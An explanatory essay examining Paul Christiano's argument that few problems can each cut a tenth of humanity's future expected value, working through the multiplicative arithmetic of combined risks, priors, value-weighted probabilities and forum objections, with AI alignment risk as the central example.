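# The prior probability that one problem costs a large share of the future's expected value

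## The claim and the quantities in it

Paul Christiano, an artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher, argued in 2019 that very few problems can each reduce the expected value of humanity's long-run future by a tenth. If many problems were that bad, he reasoned, no value would remain. We should therefore start out doubting any claim that a new problem is that bad. Christiano made the argument about AI, but it also applies to engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a permanent world dictatorship. He spoke as a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the far future.

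The source is AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the transcript of an interview from 13 August 2019. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, was interviewing researchers who were relatively hopeful that advanced AI would turn out safe. Christiano's argument does not rest on technical knowledge of the safety problems. Bergal (2020), one of the interviewers, later remarked in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that the same was true of many of the reasons these researchers gave.

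Christiano had just put the damage from a failure to align AI at 10% of the future's value. Bergal said that many people would give a higher figure and asked why his was lower. He started from the views that people who build an AI will probably build it to try to do what they want, and that "most things can't destroy the expected value of the future by 10%". Pessimism would then need a further argument, for instance that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that does what its builders want. Christiano took such arguments seriously, but he also saw several "saving throws", separate ways the catastrophe might not happen.

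The first starting point is about AI in particular, while the second, the one at issue here, is about problems in general. In the summary at the top of the transcript, AI Impacts restated the second as a claim about probability, that before looking at the details of a problem, one should think it unlikely to reduce the future's expected value by a tenth. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom the group also interviewed, put it in nearly the same terms in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Christiano's spoken version is a slightly different claim, because it limits how many problems of this size there can be, while the written version is about how likely a given problem is to be one of them.

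### Expected value and the fraction lost

The expected value of the future is the value of each possible long-run future multiplied by its probability, summed over all of them. Suppose the future will be either a flourishing civilisation worth 100 units, with a probability of 0.75, or a stagnant one worth 20 units, with a probability of 0.25. The expected value is then 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80 units.

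A scale of this sort needs a zero. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) identifies the value of humanity's future with the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Extinction today then counts as zero, and it makes sense to speak of losing a tenth or a half of the future. This benchmark works only if premature extinction would be a great loss. Greaves notes that some philosophers doubt this, either because of their views on the ethics of creating new people or because they give reducing suffering a strong priority over happiness.

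The fraction lost, or *f*, is the share by which a problem lowers this expected value, compared with the same world without that problem:

*f* = 1 − (expected value with the problem ÷ expected value without it)

If the world's expected value is 80 units without the problem and 72 with it, then *f* is 10%. Very different problems can have the same *f*.

| What the problem adds to the world | Expected value that results |
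|---|---|
| A 10% chance of immediate extinction | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72 |
| A 20% chance of an event that halves expected value | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40 = 72 |
| A certain loss of one tenth | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| A 5% chance of a future as bad as the expected one is good | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × (−80) = 72 |

Christiano's claim applies equally to all four rows. When Ronny Fernandez, another of the interviewers, asked what "10% doominess" meant, Christiano replied that the future is 10% worse in expectation than it would otherwise be, and he agreed that he meant a change in expected value. His claim therefore didn't commit him to a 10% chance of human extinction. In the last row, for example, an outcome worse than extinction reduces expected value by a tenth at half the probability extinction would need.

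The rows are equal only by the standard of expected value. Someone averse to gambling with everything humanity has may think the first row much worse than the third, and Greaves points out that people who favour another decision theory can replace expected value with their own measure of prospects. The rows also differ in what evidence bears on them. Humanity's long survival is some evidence about the chance of sudden extinction, but almost none about a guaranteed loss of a tenth of its prospects, because a civilisation could lose that much without any visible disaster.

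It also matters whether a percentage describes the loss if things go wrong or the loss averaged over every way things might go. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, asked Christiano about this in December 2021, after Christiano had said that a failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Christiano explained that this figure was unconditional, so it already included the chance that nothing goes wrong. If he knew that people would get alignment as wrong as possible, he would expect a loss close to but not quite 100%, because the result would probably be better than a barren earth.

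In simple cases, *f* is the probability of failure multiplied by the share of value that failure destroys. An *f* of 10% could mean roughly a 10% chance of losing nearly all the value or a 20% chance of losing half of it, so two people can agree on *f* and still disagree about both factors.

### Existential catastrophe

The usual term for the worst outcomes is existential catastrophe, an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, explain why the term should cover more than extinction. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans die. Most of the damage happens long before the eruption, when the regime ends any chance of a better future.

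The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already widened the definition to cover the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find a gap in this too. Suppose the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the definition omits the kind of event people most want to prevent. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, so the takeover counts as one when it happens, even if humanity later escapes.

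Under the same definition, humanity can suffer two such catastrophes in a row. If the takeover leaves a 5% chance of escape and life under the regime is worth nothing, then with the numbers used above, expected value falls from 80 units to 4. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value falls from 4 to 0. The second event destroys all the remaining value, but the loss is only 4 units, compared with 76 for the first. Because each fraction applies to the value that remains, large fractions from several problems do not simply add up. Expected value can also rise. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a large gain an "existential eucatastrophe", and escape from the regime would be one.

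How large a fraction must be lost to count as an existential catastrophe is partly a matter of choice. Greaves suggests that 90% would be a sensible threshold and that 50% would also be reasonable. A problem with an *f* of 10% falls well short of either, so it is not itself an existential catastrophe in this sense, though it may well be a one-in-ten chance of one. Christiano told Filan that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential lost.

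Any expected value also depends on which kind of probability is used to calculate it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves lists several options, including a person's own degrees of belief, the probabilities that the available evidence supports, and objective chances like those people ascribe to a coin toss or a political crisis. Christiano's percentages are his own degrees of belief.

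### Prior, base rate and reference class

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the evidence and arguments specific to it. It often comes from a record of similar cases. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely a new suspension bridge is to fail within ten years. She finds that 6 of 300 earlier suspension bridges failed in their first ten years. The 300 bridges are her reference class, the set of past cases with which she compares the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred within that class, here 2%. If she adopts 2% as her estimate before studying the drawings or the soil, then 2% is her prior.

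She could instead have used all the contractor's bridges as the reference class. If the contractor has built 30 bridges of all kinds and 3 of them failed, the base rate is 10%, five times as high. The new bridge belongs to both classes.

Christiano based his prior on a limit to how many problems could be ruinous if the future is to keep any value. He did not cite a list of past problems or count how many had been ruinous. A prior does not have to come from such a record, though his approach is unusual. Whether his argument succeeds is a separate question from whether history would support a similar number.

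### Two numbers that are easily confused

The claim involves two percentages. The first is *f*, the fraction of the future's expected value lost to a particular problem. The second is Christiano's prior, the probability that a randomly chosen problem has an *f* of at least 10%.

Suppose that, on a list of 200 problems someone has described as threats to humanity's future, 3 would each reduce the future's expected value by 20% and the other 197 by 0.1% each. A person who draws a problem at random should give a probability of 3 in 200, or 1.5%, that it reduces expected value by at least 10%. This prior is low even though three problems on the list are enormous. It is also different from her estimate of the damage the drawn problem does, which should be the average *f* across the list, about 0.4%. If she learns that she has drawn one of the three, her estimate of *f* should rise to 20%.

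A low prior therefore doesn't imply that the risk from AI is low. Someone can hold that hardly any problems cost a tenth of the future and also that AI is one of those few. This was roughly Christiano's position. He thought few problems could reach 10%, and 10% was also his rough estimate for AI, so he was treating AI as an exception. The prior determines how strong the specific arguments about AI need to be. They need to be much stronger if the starting probability is 1.5% than if it is 30%.

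The second number is hard to interpret. If *f* already averages over everything a person is unsure about, it is not obvious what she could still be unsure of when she gives a probability that *f* exceeds 10%. On the objective reading of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the risk has a definite size, and she may not know it. If *f* instead expresses her own degrees of belief, the prior is most naturally read as her forecast of where her estimate would settle once she had studied the problem properly. Both readings are workable, and the two percentages remain distinct on either.

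### What Christiano's 10% covered

Christiano's 10% figure for AI covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that is not even trying to. He told AI Impacts that this was not all AI risk, or even most of what people normally worry about. He now calls a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what its builders or users want. The 10% excludes cases in which an AI tries to help but blunders, or faithfully serves a malicious owner.

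Christiano's estimate also excluded the risk that an AI built by people will later build a hostile AI of its own. He regarded preventing this as mostly a task for the first AI, which would be better placed to do it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who were much more pessimistic than Christiano, tended to count it as part of the problem they had to solve. His number and theirs therefore differ partly because they cover different risks, although he thought they also disagreed a great deal about how hard the problem is.

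"I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number," Christiano said, adding that the true figure was below 50% and that it was above 10% if advanced AI arrived soon. He said that anyone who asked him for his estimates a second time would get different ones. Rohin Shah described the 10% as relatively optimistic, which is fair by the standards of people who work on AI risk. Christiano expected it to be lower than the figure of anyone at MIRI and higher than that of almost everyone in the world. He also thought 10% was a lot, enough to make work on the problem worthwhile.

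The narrow scope matters for the general claim too, because the meaning of "any given problem" depends on where one problem is taken to end and the next to begin. Christiano told Filan that he expects AI to speed up change of every kind, so a future nuclear war might look from the outside like a disaster caused by AI, while the people living through it would see one coordination failure among many. He compared this to asking whether nuclear war is a risk of the industrial revolution, and thought it would be reasonable to count it that way. If problems are defined this broadly, the list is short, and several of them may well each reduce the future's expected value by 10% or more. Dividing the same total risk into narrower problems makes the list longer, and fewer of them reach 10%.

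## How many problems can each cost a tenth of the future

Christiano's limit comes from multiplication. Suppose a future without any problems would be worth 100 units, and one problem costs 10% of it. That leaves 90 units. Another problem of the same size takes 10% of those 90 units and leaves 81, and one more leaves 72.9. If *n* problems each cost a fraction *f*, then the remaining share *R*, the part of the problem-free value that is left after all of them, is

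*R* = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The formula assumes that each problem removes the same fraction of value whether or not the other problems exist. Independent extinction risks fit this assumption. A civilisation that faces two such risks of 10% each has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving both.

Speaking to AI Impacts, Christiano guessed that 100 problems, each reducing the future's value by 10%, would leave about a thousandth of that value, though he wondered whether it might be far less. The correct figure is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1/38,000, which strengthens his argument because it is nearly 40 times smaller than his first guess.

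If losses simply added up, ten problems of this size would use up the whole future. Because they multiply, ten problems leave about 35%, and no number of them leaves exactly nothing. A limit on their number therefore requires a decision about how much value remains. For a given *R*, the formula becomes

*n* ≤ ln *R* ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

If half of the problem-free value remains, at most 6 problems can each have reduced the future's value by 10%, because six leave 53% and a seventh would leave 48%. If only a tenth remains, the maximum is 21.

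| Fraction each problem costs | Most problems possible if half the value remains | If a tenth remains | If a hundredth remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 229 | 458 |
| 10% | 6 | 21 | 43 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

These limits also hold when the problems are unequal. A problem that removes 30% of the future's value brings the total closer to half than one that removes 10%, so at most 6 problems can each remove 10% or more. Six is possible only if all other problems together remove very little, because after six losses of a tenth, losing more than about 6% of what remained would leave less than half the original value.

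### From a limit to a prior

Dividing the limit by the number of candidate problems gives a ceiling on the prior. Suppose someone lists 1,000 problems that might damage the long-run future, and half the problem-free value remains. At most 6 of them can cost a tenth or more, so a problem drawn at random has at most a 0.6% chance of doing so. If a tenth of the value remains, the ceiling is 2.1%. The true proportion could be much lower, or even zero.

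A list of 1,000 problems must include many that hardly anyone expects to matter in a million years. Suppose a researcher removes those and keeps 20 serious candidates. If half the future's value remains, up to 6 of the 20 can each cost a tenth or more, and the ceiling on the prior rises from 0.6% to 30%. If only a tenth of the value remains, the limit is 21 problems, more than the list contains, so the arithmetic no longer constrains the prior. Christiano spoke of "most things", and AI Impacts summarised this as "any given problem". Both phrases must refer to some list, but neither he nor AI Impacts gave one.

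The two ceilings do not contradict each other. If the researcher is good at her job, the shortlist will include all the worst problems on the long list, so a place on it is strong evidence that a problem is serious. It would be a mistake to apply the 0.6% to a problem, such as AI, that people have already picked out as unusually dangerous.

The count also depends on how finely the list divides the world's problems. Suppose engineered pandemics cost 10% of the future, half from deliberate attacks and half from laboratory accidents. If these are listed as two independent problems, each costs about 5.1%, so neither reaches a tenth. Conversely, eleven unrelated technologies that each cost 1% become a single 10.5% problem if they are grouped as "dangerous technology".

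Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) ran into a related difficulty in *Universal Doomsday* when they asked what share of civilisations survive long enough to spread to other planets. They began with a seemingly neutral prior, in which the fraction of civilisations that survive each threat is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so on average half survive. With *N* independent threats, the expected share that survives them all is 1/2ᴺ, which is about 3% for five threats and less than a tenth of 1% for ten. Splitting one threat into two, and giving each part the same prior, therefore halves the expected share of civilisations that survive.

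Christiano's reasoning avoids this because it starts from the total share of value lost. If half the value remains after 100 equal problems, each reduces the value by about 0.7%. With 1,000 problems, the figure is about 0.07%, so a longer list means a smaller average loss per problem. This approach works only for someone who already has a view about the total.

In practice nobody has a complete list of the problems. Gerig and colleagues point out that before the 1930s no one could have imagined the threat of nuclear war, so they also treat the number of threats as unknown. In one of their models, the probability of facing a given number of threats falls by a constant factor with each additional threat. If civilisations have a 50% chance of surviving each threat and the expected number of threats is three, the formula gives a 40% chance of surviving them all. (The paper prints 80%, which does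 not follow from the formula.) If there were certain to be exactly three threats, the chance would be only 12.5%. The average chance of survival is higher when the number is uncertain because there may be few threats or none, so putting the expected number of problems into *R* = (1 − *f*)ⁿ can make the future look much worse than it is.

### A small share of a large future

*R* is the expected value of the future as a fraction of the value it would have if nothing threatened or spoiled it. Because that ideal future could be enormous, the expected value could be great even if *R* is tiny. Suppose the ideal future would contain 10 quadrillion good lives, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 100 problems each reduced the remaining value by 10%, the equivalent of about 270 billion good lives would still be left, more than the number of people who have ever lived.

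So Christiano's "not going to be any value left" follows from "many problems cost a tenth" only if *R* is reasonably large, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it is. Someone can believe that *R* is 1/38,000 without making a mathematical error. She thinks that we live in a fragile world, where many problems each cost a large fraction of the future's value, and Christiano would need some other reason to persuade her otherwise. Some philosophers do think that *R* is small, because they think a single moral or political flaw could cost most of the future's value.

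A version of this objection appeared on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, when Rohin Shah posted his newsletter there. Spencer Chapman found it odd to conclude that no expected value would be left (*All of Spencer Chapman's Comments + Replies*). He imagined ten "death stars", each very likely to obliterate the earth and each reducing the future's expected value by 90%. If they arrive one after another, the value falls from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1, but never reaches zero.

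Chapman is right about the wording, and his example tests the premise well. Ten death stars would leave one ten-billionth of the problem-free value. This is a coherent but extreme view of the world, and many people would want strong evidence before accepting it. Their reluctance is a judgement about *R* that does not follow from the formula.

Published estimates of total risk can be used to estimate *R*. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Critical Review of The Precipice*, an essay that argues his figures are far too high, reports that roughly ten percentage points of this came from unaligned AI and three from engineered pandemics. If a catastrophe destroys all of the future's value and nothing else reduces it, *R* is 5/6, or 83%. One 10% problem would leave 90%, but two would leave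 81%, which is below Ord's figure. His total therefore allows for only one problem of the size Christiano had in mind, and AI is already that problem.

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a total that already includes a 10% estimate for AI can't independently show that few problems reach 10%. Ord also covered only one century and only existential catastrophes, so counting everything that reduces the future's value would give a lower *R*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the figures were meant to show the right order of magnitude. A true total of one in three would be well within that margin and would leave room for three problems at 10%.

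### Problems that share causes

Real problems are often not independent. Christiano made the same point about the "saving throws" that might prevent an AI catastrophe, since people incompetent enough to fail at the technical problem are also more likely to fail to coordinate. The same incompetence could make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity's institutions can handle every threat they meet, and that if they can't, each of 100 problems has an independent 20% chance of causing extinction. Considered alone, each problem has a 10% chance of causing extinction. Yet all 100 together leave about half the future's expected value, whereas 100 independent 10% risks would leave about 1/38,000 of it. The loss is smaller because all the risk falls in the cases where institutions are inadequate, and humanity can go extinct only once.

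The limit holds here only because *f* depends on how much would be gained by removing a single problem. Removing one of the 100 would hardly help, since the other 99 would still ruin a world with incompetent institutions. Even with only six such problems, each would have an *f* of about 5%, so none would count as a 10% problem. But people usually estimate each risk by itself, and a long list of 10% estimates made this way may be consistent with a future that keeps half its value.

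Problems can also depend on one another in the opposite way, when a catastrophe needs several things to go wrong at once. In a simplified version of Christiano's own case, AI causes a disaster only if researchers fail to work out how to align it and companies build it anyway. Solving either problem would prevent the whole loss, so each has an *f* of 10%, although the total loss from both is also 10%. If a disaster had 100 necessary conditions, there would be 100 problems with an *f* of 10% each, and *R* would still be 90%.

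The limit applies to separate routes to disaster. It doesn't hold if the list includes separate conditions that contribute to the same disaster, which is a more serious difficulty than a dispute over broad and narrow headings. People often call both "problems". For instance, they list poor international coordination alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, even though it does most of its harm by making those worse.

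### Why the fractions do not add up to 100%

Three problems that each reduce the future's value by 90% together leave a thousandth of its problem-free value. If the problem-free value is 1,000 units, the actual world is worth 1. Solving one problem raises that to 10 units, which is still only 1% of what it could be. Solving another raises it to 100, and solving the last raises it to 1,000. Each step is a tenfold improvement, but the gains are 9, 90 and 900 units, so most of the benefit comes from solving the last problem, whichever one that is.

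A forum user called MichaelA, replying to Chapman, compared this situation to the O-ring theory of economic development, in which workers have to perform every task in a production process well for any of the tasks to be worth much. He took an extreme case in which AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each guarantee a catastrophe that left nothing of value. The catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning that more than one cause is enough to bring it about. Solving one or two of the problems would achieve nothing, but solving all three would be worth an astronomical amount. *f* is undefined in this case because calculating it requires dividing zero by zero. Setting each loss at 90% instead of 100% avoids this difficulty and keeps the same structure.

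If one problem reduces the future's value by 90%, other problems can still account for more than the remaining 10%. The three fractions here add up to 270%, in a world that has lost 99.9% of its potential value. Their sum can exceed 100% because each compares the actual world with a different alternative, in which one problem is absent and the other two remain. MichaelA quoted an analogy from Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Amy performs CPR on a drowning victim while Bob calls an ambulance, and the victim would have died if either had not acted. Amy and Bob are each fully responsible for saving a life, even though they saved only one between them.

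Overdetermination also affects the value of solving a single problem. In the example, eliminating one problem adds 9 units if nobody solves the other two and 900 if other people solve both. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, counts ignoring this background risk among the errors that lead longtermists to overvalue their work. MichaelA drew the more limited conclusion that the argument might justify moving some effort from AI to other threats, to make sure that someone deals with each one. He did not think it justified abandoning longtermist work. If separate groups are working on AI, pandemics and nuclear war, all of them may need to succeed.

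Ord discusses how risks combine in chapter 6 and Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He usually measures the importance of an existential risk by how much it contributes to total risk. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four readers wrote for a competition to find weaknesses in chapter 6, criticizes the chapter's approach to setting priorities but calls its mathematics of combined risk very solid.

When risks are small, adding them up gives a good approximation of the total. On Ord's figures, removing a 10% risk from AI would lower the total risk from 16.7% to 7.4%, assuming the risks are independent. That is 9.3 percentage points, close to the 10 that subtraction gives. When risks are large, the error can reverse the order of priorities. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) give the example of two catastrophes, one that humanity has a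 4% chance of surviving and one that it has a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both is 3.6% (9% × 40%) in the first case and 3.2% (4% × 80%) in the second.

Most people find it hard to see how several large risks combine. Elga and colleagues asked 2,072 people to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and to divide $100 million among three independent threats. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when shown the factor by which spending the whole budget on each threat would multiply the chance of surviving it. The participants were members of the public, so the result may not carry over to people who work on these risks, but it is a reason to distrust quick intuitions about combined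 risks.

How much this matters depends again on *R*. In an online discussion of the study, a commenter objected that humanity's chance of surviving each threat is close to 100%, so in practice one can add the risks. Elga agreed that the effect is then very small, and said that Ord had noted the same in Appendix D. For two threats with survival chances of 90% and 99%, he calculated, a small improvement against the worse threat does only 10% more good than an equal improvement against the other. If the 90% is lowered to 80%, the advantage is about 24%. Adding the risks therefore mostly works if one accepts Christiano's premise, but someone who thinks the world is fragile has to multiply the survival chances.

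Ord's method of comparing risks also works only if existential catastrophes are about equally bad, so that only their probabilities differ. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* lists two exceptions. Some catastrophes could create vast suffering as well as destroy potential, which would make them far worse than extinction. Other risks may come mainly from technologies that also make a very good future more likely, most obviously AI. For such a technology, the size of *f* depends on what one imagines removing. Removing only failures of AI alignment would keep the benefits of AI, so *f* could well be 10%. Removing AI altogether would make the future worse if those benefits are large enough.

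## Does the limit concern probability or only where value lies

Christiano's limit assumes that the future keeps a good part of its value. A reader questioned this assumption in a comment on Rohin Shah's newsletter, *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, which had summarised the interview. The reader had gone back to the transcript and still saw no reason to accept the argument. They understood it to be that we agree the future has substantial expected value, so any large loss must be unlikely from the start, and they asked why we should agree to that. The reader thought the outside view, which estimates from similar past cases, gave good reasons not to expect a bleak future, but Christiano had not appealed to it.

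Another participant in the discussion called the reasoning an argument from consequences, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because it would be bad if true. The criticism fits Christiano's spoken words fairly well, because we may face a future with almost no value left.

### Fragile and robust worlds

Christiano answered the first reader with a different argument, which starts from a broad distribution over possible worlds, the ways our own world might turn out to be. Some are fragile, with 100 problems that each cut value by 10%, while others are robust and have no such problems. By his count, the robust worlds yield 10,000 times more value. He wrote that they will therefore tend to dominate unless someone is already very confident of living in a fragile world, or thinks that fragile worlds would be worth 10,000 times more.

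Suppose a person thinks the two kinds equally likely, and that either would be worth 1 if nothing went wrong. The robust world is worth 1. The fragile world is worth 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 0.0000266, by the formula for *R*. The expected value of the future is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.0000266 ≈ 0.50001

Nearly all of this comes from the first term. The share of total expected value that lies in a kind of world is its value-weighted probability:

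value-weighted probability = (probability of that world × its value) ÷ total expected value

The fragile world has a probability of 50% but a value-weighted probability of about 1/38,000. So Christiano's 10,000 was an underestimate, and the conclusion holds even if the person is much more pessimistic.

| Probability that the world is fragile | Share of expected value in the fragile world |
|---|---|
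| 50% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.26% |
| 99.99% | 21% |
| 99.9973% | 50% |

He thought that similar arguments apply within a single, known world. If there are several ways for things to go well, the more robust ones account for almost all the expected value. For example, a route to a good future that faces 100 dangers, each with a 10% chance of blocking it, succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while a route with only two such dangers succeeds 81% of the time. This version does concern probability, because a world with the second route open has at least an 81% chance of going well. But it assumes that the second route exists, which a pessimist would dispute.

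Christiano also extended the idea to moral uncertainty. Suppose someone is torn between a moral view on which our world is a lost cause and another on which it has good prospects. He suggested that, under a trade between the two views, the first would lose its influence over decisions here and gain influence in other worlds, where it implies more is at stake. The person would then mostly follow the second view in this world. He concluded that in all these cases a decision shouldn't depend mainly on a "hugely conjunctive event", one that requires a great many separate things to go right.

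### What is likely

The reply drew an objection that had not been apparent from Christiano's original argument. A commenter pointed out that Christiano had described where value comes from, not what is probable. If half of all worlds are fragile, we have a 50% chance of living in one, however little value it holds.

The commenter added that if most of the things that destroy worlds are technologies still to come, then fragile worlds have not yet ended, and about as many exist today as robust ones. Our survival so far is then no evidence that our world is robust. It would be evidence if civilisation had already passed through 50 of the 100 dangers and each had carried a 10% chance of extinction, because only about 1 fragile world in 190 would have survived them all. Even then, the fact that only survivors can examine the record complicates the inference.

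Another example in the discussion was a person falling from a 90-storey building. She will almost certainly hit the ground and die, but most of her expected utility lies in worlds where somebody happens to have put up a net or the beings running a simulation decide to rescue her. The commenter thought the decision theory looked right but found it "a lot less comforting than the interview made it sound."

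Suppose a woman is falling toward a pavement, and the chance that there is a net below her is 1 in 10,000. If she values only her own survival, and she can survive only if there is a net, then the value-weighted probability of a net is 100%. It makes sense for her to turn in the air so that she would land well in a net, since turning does her no harm if there isn't one. She still shouldn't expect to live. If she also cares about the people on the pavement, she should shout a warning, which can help them only if there is no net. She should use the ordinary probability for that decision.

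One commenter accepted Christiano's argument and replied that the poor prospects of fragile worlds are a reason to focus on robust ones. But the commenter found the claim misleading as first stated, and wanted the summaries of Christiano's interviews to make clear that he was talking about "value-conditioned probabilities". Some decision theories may use only these, but most people who read that a prior should be low will think of ordinary probabilities. AI Impacts' summary does not include this qualification. Rohin Shah added a note directing readers to a comment, though his next sentence still presents the low prior as a conclusion.

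Someone asked whether the proposed term was established and objected to using "probability" for anything other than actual probabilities. Value-weighted probabilities add up to 100%, and they behave like ordinary ones as long as no possible world has negative value. If some worlds do, value-weighted probabilities can be negative or exceed 100%, which degrees of belief cannot. For example, with a 75% chance of a world worth 100 and a 25% chance of one worth −80, total expected value is 55, and the two worlds' shares of it are 136% and −36%.

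### When whole families of worlds are alike

The commenter also objected that Christiano had assumed roughly equal numbers of fragile and robust worlds, with ours drawn at random from among them. The commenter suspected that most worlds are alike in this respect. Perhaps 99.99% are robust, or perhaps 99.99% are fragile, in which case ours is probably fragile too.

If there is a 50% chance that nearly all worlds are robust and a 50% chance that nearly all are fragile, nearly all the expected value comes from the first possibility. With the values used above, it contributes about 0.49995 to the total, compared with 0.00006 for the second. Even if nearly all worlds are fragile, the rare robust exceptions supply about four fifths of the little value there is.

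The objector conceded that the nature of the uncertainty makes no difference to expected value. One reply was that it might still matter, given a distinction between "logical" and "physical" risk aversion. Suppose reality contains a great many civilisations like ours. If robustness varies between them, about half will flourish, and the total outcome is fairly safe. If it depends on a fact they all share, such as how hard it is to build a trustworthy AI, then either nearly all flourish or nearly none do. Expected value is the same in both cases, but someone averse to large gambles would prefer the first.

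The distinction between value and probability still holds. In the example with two families of worlds, the overall chance of living in a fragile world is still exactly 50%. Someone with independent reasons to favour the second family, say 90% to 10%, would have to think her own world about 90% likely to be fragile, even though the robust worlds would still hold nearly all the value.

### What solving one problem gains

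Christiano's claim about decisions needs to be tested separately. An action matters because of the difference it makes, and a world can contain a great deal of value even if nothing we do can add to it. One commenter observed that if robust worlds turn out well whatever a civilisation does, we should ignore them when choosing what to do and put "all our chips" on the world being fragile.

The table shows the gain from completely solving one problem in four kinds of world, each worth 1 if it has no problems.

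| World | Value now | Value after solving one problem | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems of 10% | 0.0000266 | 0.0000295 | 0.000003 |
| No problems | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One problem of 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| One problem of 90% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

If only the first two worlds are possible, the first should determine what we do, because it is the only one where effort achieves anything, even though it holds almost none of the value. If "robust" means perfectly safe, this reverses Christiano's advice in the example he used to support it. But he didn't say that "robust" means this, and a robust world in his sense might still contain a few smaller problems worth solving.

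The last two worlds matter much more. Suppose the person gives a 1% probability to the world with a single 90% problem and divides the rest equally between the first two. Solving that problem contributes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the expected gain, compared with 0.0000015 from the fragile world. About 99.98% of the expected gain therefore comes from a world that has a 1% probability and holds only about 0.2% of total expected value. Neither its ordinary nor its value-weighted probability shows how important it is for her decision.

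The same commenter had described a case like this one, in which a single danger cuts expected value by 10% if a civilisation takes it seriously and by 90% if it doesn't, so taking it seriously saves 80% of expected value. The commenter suggested that perhaps such worlds should dominate our decisions if they are probable enough. The person who had mentioned an argument from consequences proposed a similar working assumption, that some dangers are likely to destroy the future unless people make a concerted effort to understand and correct them.

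Rohin Shah's estimates illustrate how much probability, value and potential gain can differ in a realistic case. He put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, without additional work by longtermists, at about 90%. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if AI abilities made a sudden leap instead of growing gradually, though he was very unsure of this and said he found such a world confusing. In the newsletter, he gave no probability for a sudden leap. This example assumes that it is 10% and that a catastrophe destroys everything of value. The chance of catastrophe with gradual progress must then be about 3.3% for the overall chance to be 10%.

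On these numbers, worlds with a sudden leap have 10% of the probability and only 3.3% of the expected value. But they account for 70% of what safety work could gain, because 7 of the 10 percentage points of risk lie there. A researcher who concentrated on the worlds with the most value would give them little attention, which could be a serious mistake.

It might also be the right choice, because the calculation leaves out how hard the problems are. According to Shah's summary of the interview, a concerted effort could reduce the loss from AI from 10% to 5%. In a world where AI is the only problem, this gains 0.05. If the same effort would reduce a 90% problem only to 89%, it would gain 0.01, so work on the smaller problem gains five times as much. A problem may destroy most of the future because nobody can find a solution. Worlds with a problem that is both large and solvable ought to dominate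 action.

The fragile world, too, looks hopeless only when people solve its problems one at a time. Solving 50 of the 100 would raise its value from 0.003% of the maximum to about 0.5%, and a single remedy for all 100 would gain nearly all of the maximum. If many of the dangers came from poor international coordination, for instance, improving it could be worth far more than the 0.000003 in the table. Without such a remedy, Christiano's warning about conjunctive events holds up well.

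Another commenter thought the argument suggested choosing as we would want similar civilisations to choose, instead of considering only what we ourselves can cause. If many civilisations face the same decision and reason about it the same way, we could ask which policy would do the most good if they all followed it. The choice of policy would make almost no difference to civilisations that are beyond help or in no danger, so this approach also gives the most weight to those whose fate depends on what they do.

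### From expected value back to the prior

Philosophers have since argued over a similar use of expected value. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on Reflective Altruism, a blog critical of longtermism, quotes Richard Yetter Chappell on the hypothesis that the present is an unusually dangerous period. Chappell says the hypothesis can properly shape judgements of expected value without being established or even probable, because a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough. The post calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and notes that it does not directly answer the objection that the hypothesis is implausible or lacks evidence.

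The complaint applies in part to Christiano's reply. If robust worlds have a probability of 0.01%, they still hold 79% of expected value, but the whole future is then worth only about 0.013% of what it could be. The reader who first objected asked why the future couldn't be that bleak. Showing that robust worlds hold most of the value doesn't answer this question, because it doesn't establish how probable those worlds are.

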